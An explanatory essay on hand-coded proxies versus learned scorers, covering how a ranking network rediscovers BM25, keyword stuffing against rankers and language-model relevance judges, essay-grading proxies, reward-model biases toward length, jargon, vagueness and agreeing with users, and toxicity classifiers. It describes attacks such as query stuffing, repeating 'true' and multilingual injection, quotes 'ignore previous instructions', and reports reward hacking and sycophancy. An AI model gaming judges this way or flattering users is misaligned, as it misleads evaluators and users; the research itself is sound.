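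Hand-coded ranking formulas count the words that a query and a document share, as a proxy for the document's relevance. The best-known formula, BM25, grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others, and first ran in a search system at City University in London. "BM" stands for "best matching".

### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 gives a document points for each query word it contains and adds them up:

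score = sum over query words of rarity × (k₁ + 1) × f / (f + k₁ × L)

L = 1 − b + b × (document's length / average length)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. Engineers usually set the constant k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and the constant b between 0.5 and 0.8.

A word's rarity is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of documents in the collection to the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has a rarity of 9.2, and a word found in 100,000 has a rarity of 2.3. A match on the rarer word is worth four times as many points.

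The fraction gives repeated words diminishing returns. In a document of average length (L = 1), with k₁ = 1.2, a word counts 1.00 if it occurs once, 1.38 if it occurs twice and 1.96 if it occurs ten times, and it can never count more than 2.2. BM25's designers assumed that a document either is or is not about the topic a word stands for, so repeating the word only adds evidence that it is. The exact formula that follows from this assumption is messy and its parameters are hard to estimate, so the designers replaced it with a simple curve of about the same shape.

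The last term corrects for length, since a long document contains more words of every kind. The formula should divide the counts by the length if the author is wordy, but leave them unchanged if the document covers more material. The constant b sets a compromise between the two. With b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts 0.71, compared with 1.00 in a document of average length. People who grade writing, by contrast, often treat length as a sign of quality.

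BM25 has two well-known faults. A passage that mentions only "automobiles" gets no points for the query "cars", and a passage that contains all the right words scores well even if it doesn't answer the question. Website owners have long exploited the second fault by filling pages with likely search terms, which is known as keyword stuffing. Diminishing returns limit the gain from repeating a word, but a page still gets full points for the first occurrence of each query word.

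### Inside a ranking network

In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) looked for these parts in a small ranking network based on the language model MiniLM. The network has 12 layers and 33 million weights. It was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages that people had marked as answering them. It reads a query and a passage together and returns a single score, without being given word counts or a table of how rare each word is.

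Each layer has 12 attention heads, which let every word take in information from the others. For each word, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over all the words in the input, and words with more weight contribute more.

To see which heads respond to a matching word, Lu and colleagues made pairs of passages that differed by one word. One passage began as "Quebec is a small city in Canada", and its partner had an extra "Quebec" at the end. In a second set of pairs, the extra word was merely similar in meaning, such as "Toronto". The team then used path patching, a version of the patching method that follows information from one part of a network to another:

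1. They ran the network on both passages and saved all the activations.
2. They ran it on the original passage again, but gave one head the output it had produced for the altered passage. They held everything else fixed except one later part of the network, and recorded how that part's output changed.
3. They put this changed output into another run on the original passage and measured the change in the score. The change shows how much of the extra word's effect passes directly from the head to the later part.

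They worked backwards from the final score and found three groups of heads. Thirteen matching heads in the first nine layers link query words to the same or similar words in the passage. Two heads in later layers spread information about the rarest query words to the rest of the query. Four heads in the eleventh layer then gather the matches into the score. Three of these attend more to rarer query words, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88, while the fourth attends mostly to common ones.

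The team tested the matching heads causally by replacing the output of all thirteen with their average output, which lowered the mean score of passages with an extra query word from 5.1 to −4.4. The heads that mattered for an extra "Quebec" mattered about equally for an extra "Toronto", so the network treats exact and approximate matches in almost the same way.

In most matching heads, the first occurrence of a query word raised attention sharply and later ones added little, as in BM25. Some levelling off was inevitable, though, because a head's attention weights sum to 1. The evidence for a length correction is weaker. Adding irrelevant sentences raised the matching heads' attention while the final score fell, so something later in the network must make the correction, but the team did not identify it.

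The network stores word rarity in its embedding matrix, the table that turns each word into a list of numbers before the first layer. Lu and colleagues split this table into directions, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. A word's position along the first direction had a correlation of −0.71 with its rarity in MS MARCO. The correlation is negative because rarer words tend to sit at the low end.

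To check that the network uses this direction, the team edited it. In one example, the query was "computer science department number", and one document was the word "computer" three times while the other was "science" three times. Moving "computer" towards the rare end raised the "computer" document's score, and moving it towards the common end lowered the score. Larger edits mostly had larger effects, with some small reversals.

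### How much of the score the formula explains

Lu and colleagues then tried to rebuild the network's score from these parts alone:

score ≈ sum over query words of (w₁ × rarity + w₂ × match + w₃ × rarity × match)

Here rarity is the word's position along the first direction of the embedding matrix, with the sign reversed. The match is a weighted sum of the word's attention to the passage in the thirteen matching heads, with one weight per head. The team fitted the weights separately for each query length, using 12 collections of documents, and tested the result on held-out data. The median correlation with the network's scores was 0.84, while BM25's correlation with those scores was 0.46.

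Squaring the correlations shows that the reconstruction accounts for about 71% of the variation in the network's scores and BM25 for about 21%. The comparison somewhat favors the reconstruction, because it uses the network's own attention and its weights were fitted to the network's scores. As a control, the team put random numbers into the formula, and the correlation was practically zero. Using attention from thirteen other heads would have been a harder test.

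For each query, the team used only the ten documents that BM25 ranked highest. All of these match the query's words fairly well, so their BM25 scores differ less, which probably lowers the correlation between BM25 and the network. The test therefore also included few, if any, documents that answer a query in entirely different words.

The reconstruction was less successful at ranking than at predicting scores. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the network and 0.35 for the formula filled with random numbers. BM25 averaged 0.53, slightly more than the network.

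Lu and colleagues suggest that the missing part of the score may come from nonlinear effects, parts of the network they did not examine, or general knowledge. They acknowledge choosing BM25 for comparison because it is well known. Other word-matching formulas use the same components and might fit as well. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the network weights matches by rarity than that it computes BM25 in particular.

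The network learned a version of BM25 that counts matches by degree, whereas in BM25 itself a word either matches or doesn't. This fixes one of BM25's faults, because a passage about automobiles can now score well for "cars". But it also introduces a new kind of error, because a mention of Toronto can count towards a query about Quebec.

### Do other ranking networks do the same?

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues studied the same network and two larger ones with a different method. They compared how strongly each head links the query to relevant passages and to unrelated ones. Both heads that stood out in MiniLM were among the thirteen Lu and colleagues had found. All three networks had heads that link identical words and other heads, mostly in later layers, that link different words with related meanings.

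The largest network's best matching heads were also the easiest to mislead. They no longer stood out when the irrelevant passages came from BM25, which retrieves passages that share many words with the query.

One of the team's experiments suggests that MiniLM may start by rating a passage as relevant and subtract for bad signs, whereas BM25 starts from zero and adds points for matches. MiniLM's score comes from a marker at the start of the input, which normally gathers information from the words. Using one query and an unrelated passage, the team cut off all attention except the marker's attention to itself. The stronger that attention was, the more relevant the network rated the passage, though a single query and passage are thin evidence.

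Larger language models resemble BM25 less clearly. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) compared a model with 7 billion weights before and after it was trained to rank passages. In its middle layers, the trained model paid more attention to rare words and to links between passage and query, but attention to exact word matches mostly fell. These findings are correlations, and they describe changes from the original model, which may already have linked repeated words. Vast and colleagues also describe a study that probed language models trained for ranking. The study could recover how many of the query's words a passage contained, but found no linear trace of the BM25 score.

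### Where the match may have come from

MiniLM is unlikely to have memorized BM25 from text. It is small, it can only output a score, and it matches BM25 in how it combines words, which training on a description of the formula could not have directly produced.

However, MiniLM may have inherited part of the rule, because engineers trained it on general text before they trained it to rank. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence of word rarity in the embeddings of BERT, a general language model. Attention heads that link repeated words also appear in language models unrelated to search. Training on search data may mainly have connected parts that already existed.

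Word counting may also come from the training labels. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* that matching words can sway human assessors too. A network trained on labels from such assessors would learn to count words even where counting is a mistake. But rare words shared by the query and the passage are also good evidence of relevance, so a network could learn to count them even from perfect labels. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the same network from random weights, or on labels from assessors who had been warned about word matches.

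### Keyword stuffing against ranking networks

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tried keyword stuffing on the same MiniLM network. They took random passages unrelated to a query, pasted the query at the start one to three times, and ranked each stuffed passage among the 100 that BM25 had retrieved for that query.

| Copies of the query | BM25's count for each query word | Stuffed passage ranked first | Stuffed passage in the top five |
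|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.0% | 36.9% |
| 2 | 1.38 | 21.9% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 24.7% | 50.9% |

The BM25 column assumes k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length. Extra copies help less and less in every column, which fits the diminishing returns that Lu and colleagues found in the matching heads. The comparison is loose because the chance of ranking first is not a score.

The network and BM25 therefore share the flaw of rewarding a passage for containing the query even when it says nothing about the subject. Tamber and Lin did not rank the stuffed passages with BM25, so it is unknown in which of the two the flaw is worse. The network's ranking also depends on where the query appears, a weakness BM25 does not have because it ignores word order. A passage with one copy of the query ranked first in 13.0% of cases when the copy was at the start, 5.6% when it was in the middle and 2.3%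 when it was at the end.

If the flaw came from tight limits, larger networks should have less of it. Tamber and Lin tested two sizes of another ranking network, MonoT5. With three copies of the query pasted in, the stuffed passage came first in 29.3% of cases for the version with 220 million weights and in 27.2% for the version with 770 million. When the pasted queries preceded random words instead of a real passage, the larger version did worse, at 39.0% compared with 32.8% for the smaller one.

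They also compared two versions of E5, a network that searches a whole collection by turning queries and passages into lists of numbers. One version was trained only on pairs of texts from the web, and the other was also trained on labelled search data. A stuffed passage with one copy of the query came first in 6.8% of searches with the first version and in none with the second. With three copies, it came first in 14.6% of searches with the first version and 20.4% with the second. The labels cannot be the only source of the flaw, since the version trained without them also had it.

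Ranking networks can also have flaws that no word-counting formula has. MonoT5 reads the query and the passage in a fixed template and predicts whether the next word is "true" or "false". *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) describes how repeating the word "true" in a passage can raise its score. BM25 would ignore the word unless it was in the query.

Detecting stuffed passages is easier than making a ranker immune to them. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on such passages, and it missed at most 2.2% of those with pasted queries in any collection. It did worse on passages with unrelated sentences added, missing 8.9% of them in a collection about COVID-19. A second classifier, which differed only in the kind of added sentences it was trained on, missed more than 10% of the passages with pasted queries in two collections.

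### Language models as judges of relevance

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human assessors because the models are cheaper. The model receives a query, a passage and the grading scale, and returns a grade. Researchers can use these grades to compare search systems and as training labels for new ones.

Alaofi and colleagues had nine language models grade passages for relevance, using three different prompts each, and compared the results with human grades. Several models agreed with the human assessors about as well as assessors agree with one another. When the models erred, they usually graded a passage too high. The irrelevant passages that GPT-4 accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for the irrelevant passages it rejected.

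The team then built passages that were certain to be irrelevant by inserting the query into 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often when the team scattered the query's words through the passage instead of inserting the whole query. When the team added query text to real but irrelevant passages, GPT-4 graded more of them above 0 than it had with random words, though usually only a 1.

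Agreement with human assessors did not reliably predict these errors. Across all combinations of model and prompt, those with better agreement tended to make fewer stuffing errors (correlation −0.68). But with the simplest prompt, models agreed well with the assessors and were much easier to fool, so a team that checked only average agreement could have chosen that prompt.

GPT-4o, a later model, resisted stuffing well in this study and in tests by Tamber and Lin, where it almost never gave a stuffed passage a high grade. It did much worse when Tamber and Lin put one random sentence at the start of a relevant passage. In 53% of cases it still graded the passage perfectly relevant, a grade meant for passages devoted to the query. BM25 has a similar weakness, since an unrelated sentence lowers a passage's score only slightly, through the length correction.

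Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested the effect of matching words separately from that of matching meanings. They took passages that both people and four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, had graded irrelevant, added one of three sentences to the start of each, and gave them to the models. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence answered the question without using its words, by saying that these orange cyprinids increase in size throughout their lives. The second used the words but didn't answer the question, calling "goldfish" and "grow" an example of word grouping. The third was the query itself.

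| Added sentence | BM25 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| An answer without the query's words | No points | Mostly grade 1 or 2 |
| The query's words without an answer | Full points for each word | Gemma graded it much like a real answer; Qwen mostly gave 0 |
| The query itself | Full points for each word | Gemma mostly gave 3; Qwen and Mistral were fooled much less |

All of the models' scores reflected meaning to some extent, which BM25's cannot do. Gemma still scored the bare query above a real answer, a flaw it shares with BM25. But it does not share BM25's method of counting separate words, because it scored the query far above a meaningless sentence containing the same words, and BM25 would score those two almost equally.

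The differences between models suggest that the task does not make the flaw inevitable. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) reports a similar difference outside search, between language models that judged whether texts met the principles of financial regulation. Two judges from different model families gave very different verdicts on the same keyword-stuffed texts, and their agreement beyond chance fell to 0.16, where 1 is perfect. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be less prone to the flaw.

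Keyword stuffing can also work in more ways when a system matches by meaning. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted query phrases in eight languages into passages and had two open models grade their relevance. With English phrases, the share of false positives rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B, though the paper also gives lower starting rates of 19% and 23%. A language model prompted to remove planted text caught instructions such as "ignore previous instructions", but usually left query phrases in place. When the team prompted it to look for queries, it removed nearly all of them, though some reworded ones still got through.

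Vietnamese phrases worked about as well as English ones, raising the rates to 31% and 36%. BM25 would give a Vietnamese phrase almost no points for an English query, so counting matching words would have avoided the models' error on these passages.

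## Judging writing: length and style as stand-ins for quality

Writing quality, like relevance, is a human judgement, and engineers began to approximate it by computer in the 1960s. In December 1964 Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut to see whether a program could grade school essays. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, from "proxes", the countable features that correlate with them. For example, a computer of that time could not judge whether a student's words were apt, but it could count how many were uncommon.

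### Thirty measures of an essay

At least four teachers graded each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 "proxes" in each, which were stand-ins for quality that people had chosen. They included sentence length, prepositions, most punctuation marks, and whether there was a title. A regression then found the weights that brought the weighted sum of these measures as close as possible to the teachers' grades.

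| Measure | Correlation with the grade | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Paragraphs | 0.06 | −0.11 |

Length has the largest weight of the 30 measures, although several others correlate more strongly with the grades on their own. The measures of word choice overlap, so each adds little to the rest, while essay length probably adds separate information.

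The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' grades, so it accounted for about half of their variation. As a harder test, Page fitted the weights to 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. Correlations between pairs of judges, counting the program as a fifth judge alongside four humans, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the program's correlations with the humans were similar to the humans' correlations with each other.

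Page revived the project in the 1990s. Education Week (1995), reporting on a test with 1,314 essays from a licensing exam for teachers, noted that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. The raters may do so because longer essays have more content, or because length impresses them. A regression on their grades cannot distinguish between these reasons and gives longer essays higher scores either way.

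Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, showed that such measures can reward nonsense. His BABEL Generator produces grammatical essays with no meaning. Engadget (2014) quoted one sentence, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent", and reported that such essays could score 90% or better. According to Perelman's own account, *BABEL Generator*, the essays scored highly on every grading system tested, including the testing company ETS's e-rater. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center criticises e-rater for favouring long and rarely used words, much as Page's formula did.

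ETS researchers later built a filter that flags BABEL essays. In the abstract of *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) dismissed the filter as solving a problem that does not exist, since BABEL was only ever a research tool. He also argued in the paper that students could insert the right proxies into any essay, however incoherent. Page's correlation of 0.71 came from pupils who were trying to write well, and those who used long words tended to have a good vocabulary. That link breaks when writers aim for the score, just as keywords become a poor guide to a web page's content when its owner stuffs the page with them.

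### From comparisons to a score

A reward model scores writing, as Page's formula does, but without a list of measures. Engineers usually take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer.

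Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training pushes the scores toward each other more than twice as strongly.

Suppose the model can detect only which answer is longer, and people chose the longer one in 60% of pairs. The loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher, because the formula then returns exactly 60%. The model's estimate of the preference is correct, but it ranks the longer answer first in every pair, including the 40% in which people preferred the shorter one.

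### Length: first rewarded, then penalised

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three sets of comparisons. To test whether a preference for longer answers came from the labels, they discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then retrained the models.

| Comparisons | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Correlation after balancing |
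|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, labelled by people | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange, by upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD, by prompting a model to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

In the first two sets the correlation disappeared, which is good evidence that the models had learned it from the labels. In the third it hardly changed, so length there was probably correlated with some other feature of the better answers. The original labels favoured longer answers only mildly, but Singhal and colleagues found that the models learned little from most pairs and a great deal from a few easy ones, which mostly favoured length. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer.

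Longer answers often contain more, so people's choices between ordinary answers don't show whether they like length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o lengthen an answer without changing anything else, then shorten the result, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs. Excluding ties, the majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1%.

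The labels used to train those four models don't seem to explain the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same relation to people's choices in the training data as in the controlled pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter one. The models may have picked up their preference for length from a few easy examples, as in the earlier study, or from the language models they started as.

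Newer reward models are often biased against long answers instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems, where padding cannot make a correct answer wrong. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right one of either 171 or 477 words. The oldest model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance when the right answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models were less likely to pick the right answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

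Language models that judge answers directly have changed in the same way. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when that answer was padded with redundant text. Padding the worse answer hardly affected the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 more of every 100 verdicts than showing these judges the same prompt twice did.

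Some of these changes may reflect sound judgement, since people also dislike padding, although the prompt told the judges to ignore length. Other tests give different results. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two other models preferred expanded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length preference in any of 21 judges, with the caveat that the result comes from one set of instructions and one measure of length.

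### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested other features with the same kind of rewritten pairs. Their reward models preferred an answer formatted as a list in 89.5% of cases, and people did so about as often. The models copied this preference from the people who labelled their training data, who had chosen the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. Page's program had no measure for lists, and its paragraph count was almost unrelated to the grades.

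Jargon is closer to what the essay graders used, because technical terms tend to be long and uncommon. People preferred the version with added jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. In the training data, labellers had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with real expertise, so people who dislike needless jargon can still choose more answers that contain it. The models learned that correlation from the data without learning the dislike of needless jargon. Page's formula had the same fault, which BABEL exploited with its strange vocabulary.

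The models handled vagueness worse than the essay engineers did. They preferred an answer that touched on many points without detail in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs. The training labels show no matching preference, so this one seems to have arisen in the models themselves. The human figures are less independent here, because the researchers judged these specialised answers themselves. In the 1960s Jack Hiller, who worked with Page, drew up lists of vague and opinionated wording and found that both kinds went with lower grades, so a grader that used those lists would have marked vague essays down.

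Judges from 2026 also penalise some signs of effort that older ones rewarded. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, adding an invented citation to an answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it. Adding one to the better answer made the typical 2026 judge 36 points less likely to choose that answer, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone made the judge 68 points less likely to choose it. Penalising an invented citation may well be correct, and the rewrites for tone may also have made the answers less clear.

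### Confidence and agreement with the reader

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. No humans judged the same pairs, so it is unclear whether the models copied this preference from people or exaggerated it.

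A reward model receives the user's message along with the answer, so it can learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, a bias known as sycophancy. Essay-scoring engineers had no equivalent stand-in for quality. Page's program measured only the essay, so it could not check whether the essay agreed with a reader's opinion.

At least part of this bias came from the human labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of human comparisons, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Three language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

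Those pairs concerned opinions, where agreeing is not clearly a mistake. Fein and colleagues instead used questions with known answers, and kept only those a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion weights | 58% | 99.6% |
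| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. The two Skywork-Qwen models had the same kind of training, and the larger one agreed with wrong users much less often, which is consistent with limited capacity causing part of the flaw. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the AllenAI model is as large as the larger Skywork-Qwen model and agreed with wrong users more than twice as often. The comparison is also rough, since each model was tested only on the questions it could answer.

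*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured the same tendency by scoring 128 sampled answers per prompt, 64 that agreed with the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

A model can also become more deferential after its original training. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that most people preferred the worse answer. This changed 6% of the verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, and 26% and 27% of those from two products built on it, which return probabilities instead of text. The researchers could not tell whether the extra training or the new format caused the difference.

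### Training a model against the score

A small error in a reward model can grow when engineers use its scores to train a language model. The standard method limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the usual formula for the result. For a choice between two answers, it comes to

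odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

In the earlier example, people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and its score was 0.41 higher. If the language model at first writes long and short answers equally often, then with β = 1 it ends up writing the long answer 60% of the time, which matches people's choices. With β = 0.1, which puts more pressure on the model to score well, the odds of a long answer rise to 58 to 1, or 98%, even though the labels and the reward model are the same.

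Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04 and found that training against the reward model raised the average length of answers from 100 to 230 tokens, or word pieces, on the WebGPT task and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, so nearly all of it had come from writing more. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit.

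They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of language models preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for normal training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Such judges can be biased towards longer answers, but that does not fully explain these results. On both tasks, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only about half of the comparisons, even though these answers were longer still.

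### Which corrections work?

The most direct correction is to subtract points for length. Singhal and colleagues tried this, and on two of their three tasks the language model then failed to improve its reward. Balancing the labels also had mixed results. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, however, a language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the panel preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time.

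A length penalty can also make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with and without one. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Hedging takes words, and reward models already score confident answers higher, so dropping the hedges was an easy way to shorten answers.

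Agreement did not change significantly in the training experiment, although it could have grown in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined eight language models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not.

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models by deleting the direction in their activations that separates long answers from short ones. Researchers use the same kind of removal as a causal test. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Afterwards the models tended to score the hedged version higher when an answer was wrong and the direct version higher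 when it was right. The method failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement when users were wrong also reduced it when they were right or caused other problems.

Another option is to add counterfactual pairs to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that labellers had rejected, rewrote them to be longer, vaguer or more jargon-heavy, and trained the reward models to reject those versions too.

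| Version preferred | Before | After training on all three biases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| With jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vaguer | about 61% | 38.5% | not stated |

Correcting one bias at a time, with lists and flattery included, reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, both within the margin of error. The models had not preferred either feature more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

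Rubrics split a judgement into separate criteria. In 1966 Page had English teachers grade 256 essays separately on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity. The same 30 surface measures predicted all five traits, with correlations from 0.62 for organisation to 0.73 for style, and even creativity reached 0.71. Lukassen and colleagues asked eight judges that return probabilities about helpfulness, accuracy and four other criteria, one at a time, and averaged the answers. With this method rather than a single question in the same layout, irrelevant cues changed slightly more verdicts for five of the judges, slightly fewer for two, and the same number for one. Neither test involved training a language model against a rubric, so neither shows how well a rubric would hold up in training.

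Standard benchmarks cannot show whether any of these corrections is safe to use. Lamparth and colleagues proved that the same reward model with the same correction can produce identical results on stored answers, yet lead to success with one starting model and failure with another. The test therefore has to include the system in use, as with the turbulence formula that matched stored data but broke simulations. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a language model briefly against the corrected score, or having it pick the best of many answers, and then measuring its accuracy along with length, confidence and agreement. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough such evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

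## Detecting harm: word lists and refusals

The oldest hand-coded way to detect harmful text is a list of banned words. A program blocks any message that contains a word on the list. The list is a proxy for harm, much as matching words are a proxy for relevance in search, and it has two well-known faults.

A word list blocks harmless text. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Matching only whole words avoids that mistake, but the filter will still treat an insult and a news report about the insult alike. A word list also misses harmful text that contains no banned words, such as a post claiming that some group of people belongs in a zoo.

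A trained classifier receives the whole message, so it could in principle avoid both errors. Early toxicity classifiers made both.

### Identity words in toxic comments

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early versions of the network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

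The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, the share of comments with this word that were toxic was about

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

People on Wikipedia often used the word "gay" in insults, so a classifier given only that word would be right more often than not to call the comment toxic. The network therefore learned to treat "gay" like a banned word, although nobody had put it on a list.

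To test this explanation, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the affected identity words, and nearly all were harmless. As a control, the team trained other networks with the same number of random passages instead. They tested all the networks on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which differed mainly in the group they mentioned. The targeted passages reduced the differences in false alarm rates between groups by 29%, while the random passages increased them by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance in the data therefore caused a good part of the error, though some of the error remained.

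### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test for both errors. They interviewed staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases of 29 kinds. Eighteen kinds are hateful, and the other eleven are harmless but use similar language. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants".

The team tested two copies of BERT, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

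| Test cases | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: openly stated hatred | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Hateful: implied contempt | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hateful: slurs used as insults | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless: slurs reclaimed by the group | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Harmless: "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
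| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: ordinary swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja's results look most like those of a word list. It caught half the insults that used slurs but hardly any hatred expressed without them. It also flagged every reclaimed use of four slurs and no reclaimed use of a fifth, as a program that looks up words would. Little is publicly known about how it worked, so it may have contained an actual list.

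The other three classifiers had learned something broader than a word list. They accepted ordinary swearing, which a profanity filter would block. But they flagged sentences that defend a group against violence, even though these contain no banned word, presumably because threats often combine a group's name with a word like "die". All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used as insults, although the two tests used different mixes of slurs.

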